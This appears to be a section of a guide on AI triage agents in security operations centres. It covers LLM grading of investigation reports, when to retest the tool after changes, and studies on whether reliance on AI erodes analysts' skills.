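Since people can read only a small sample, a team may want a second model to grade the tool's reports. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) tested this idea at Panasonic. They interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good report and wrote a checklist, with items such as whether the evidence supports each observation and whether someone has looked at related alerts. Five of the practitioners then scored 50 reports on the items relevant to each, and the researchers compared these scores with scores from several language models.

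A model that applied the checklist directly gave scores that were too high, while one that first broke each item into detailed questions was often too harsh. The researchers' system, MESSALA, combines both approaches. When it ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, its scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the practitioners', where 1 would be perfect agreement, so it followed their general view but often differed from them on individual items. Grading one report took just over three minutes and cost about four cents, while managers at Panasonic's own SOC spend more than half an hour on feedback.

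One report concerned a newly replaced device that had contacted three others. Its author presumed that maintenance work that day was the reason. The simple grader accepted this explanation, but MESSALA flagged that the report never linked the maintenance to these particular connections. A careful reviewer should notice this kind of gap in any closure that relies on a change ticket.

But the study did not test whether a model can recognise a wrong verdict. All 40 of the real reports concluded that the alert was benign, and a model had written the other ten. The graders also saw only the reports, not the logs. A well-argued report can rest on a search that missed the attack, and a grader can't detect this without running its own search. Such a model could flag badly reasoned closures for people to review, but its scores can't replace the random sample.

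### When to test again

Test results apply to the tool and the organisation as they were during the test. A new model is the clearest reason to test again, and changed instructions are another. A vendor may replace the model behind its product without the customer noticing, so the contract should require notice and allow the customer to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

APTInvestBench showed that changes to the logs can also affect what an agent finds, so a team should retest when it adds or drops a log source, changes a format or keeps records for less time.

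A new business system changes what activity is normal. If the company moves its payroll to a cloud service, the agent may escalate hundreds of legitimate logins, or it may learn to dismiss both those and unusual logins. A merger, a new office or rewritten detection rules can have similar effects. A new method of attack can too, even if nothing inside the company has changed.

Retesting takes less work if the team keeps a fixed set of past alerts and planted attacks, with the answers stored where the tool can't read them. The team should run each case several times, because the tool's verdict may vary. It should also add new cases regularly, or it will end up choosing tools and instructions that happen to suit the old ones. After a major change, the tool can return to silent running until it passes the tests.

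### How analysts keep their skill

Audits and hard cases need capable analysts, who have traditionally learned by handling routine alerts. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that if AI takes over ticket triage and log analysis, the industry will eliminate the work that trains its future experts. The paper cites medical studies in which practitioners who relied on AI diagnosis became less able to work independently. The warning is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements from a SOC.

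The closest measurements come from students and programmers. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, examined six years of records from Carnegie Mellon's online security competitions. They found a 43-percentage-point gap in improvement rates between cohorts from before and after AI tools became common, and they argue that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. But different people may have entered in different years, and when an AI solves a challenge, the record doesn't show what the student could have done alone. Security Boulevard's *AI in Security* (2026), an article promoting a security product, cites an Anthropic study in which developers who used AI scored 17 percentage points lower when tested on code they had just written. Writing code is a different job from judging alerts, and because the test came immediately afterwards, it doesn't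 show a lasting loss.

A trial at the security company eSentire provides better evidence of how working analysts use a language model. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024 (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs in the SOC*). About 31% of the questions were about commands, usually what one did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. CSIRO (2025) concluded that analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them decide for themselves.

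That may be true, but the 4% has other explanations. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the facts needed for a verdict. Its explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behaviour without analysts asking for an opinion. The study counted what analysts asked but did not measure how often the answers influenced their decisions.

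The study did not measure skill either. An analyst who asks what a command does may learn to read the next one, or may just ask again. A few of the longer conversations were clearly attempts to learn, for example about how authentication works. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on the accuracy or speed of investigations. Use was also very uneven, with one analyst asking about 600 of the questions. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience. Even that may not show how agents affect skill, because analysts who question a chatbot still work on the alert, but they lose that practice when an agent closes it.

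After about three months, one analyst at the university SOC said of the agent, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The analyst also said it left more time to go deeper into each ticket. Banstola and colleagues did not test whether the analyst's unaided work had improved or worsened. Managers had limited the agent to people with at least six months in the job, so the study offers no evidence about beginners who start with an agent.

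Before better studies are available, an organisation can have junior analysts review part of the audit sample without seeing the tool's verdict, then discuss their answers with a senior colleague the same day. Planted attacks give them prompt and certain feedback when they miss one, which the ordinary queue rarely does. Nobody has shown that this works as well as months of routine triage, but the SOC can check by testing analysts on a set of planted cases twice a year with the tool switched off. If their scores fall, the SOC can return some routine alerts to people, even if the tool handles them well.
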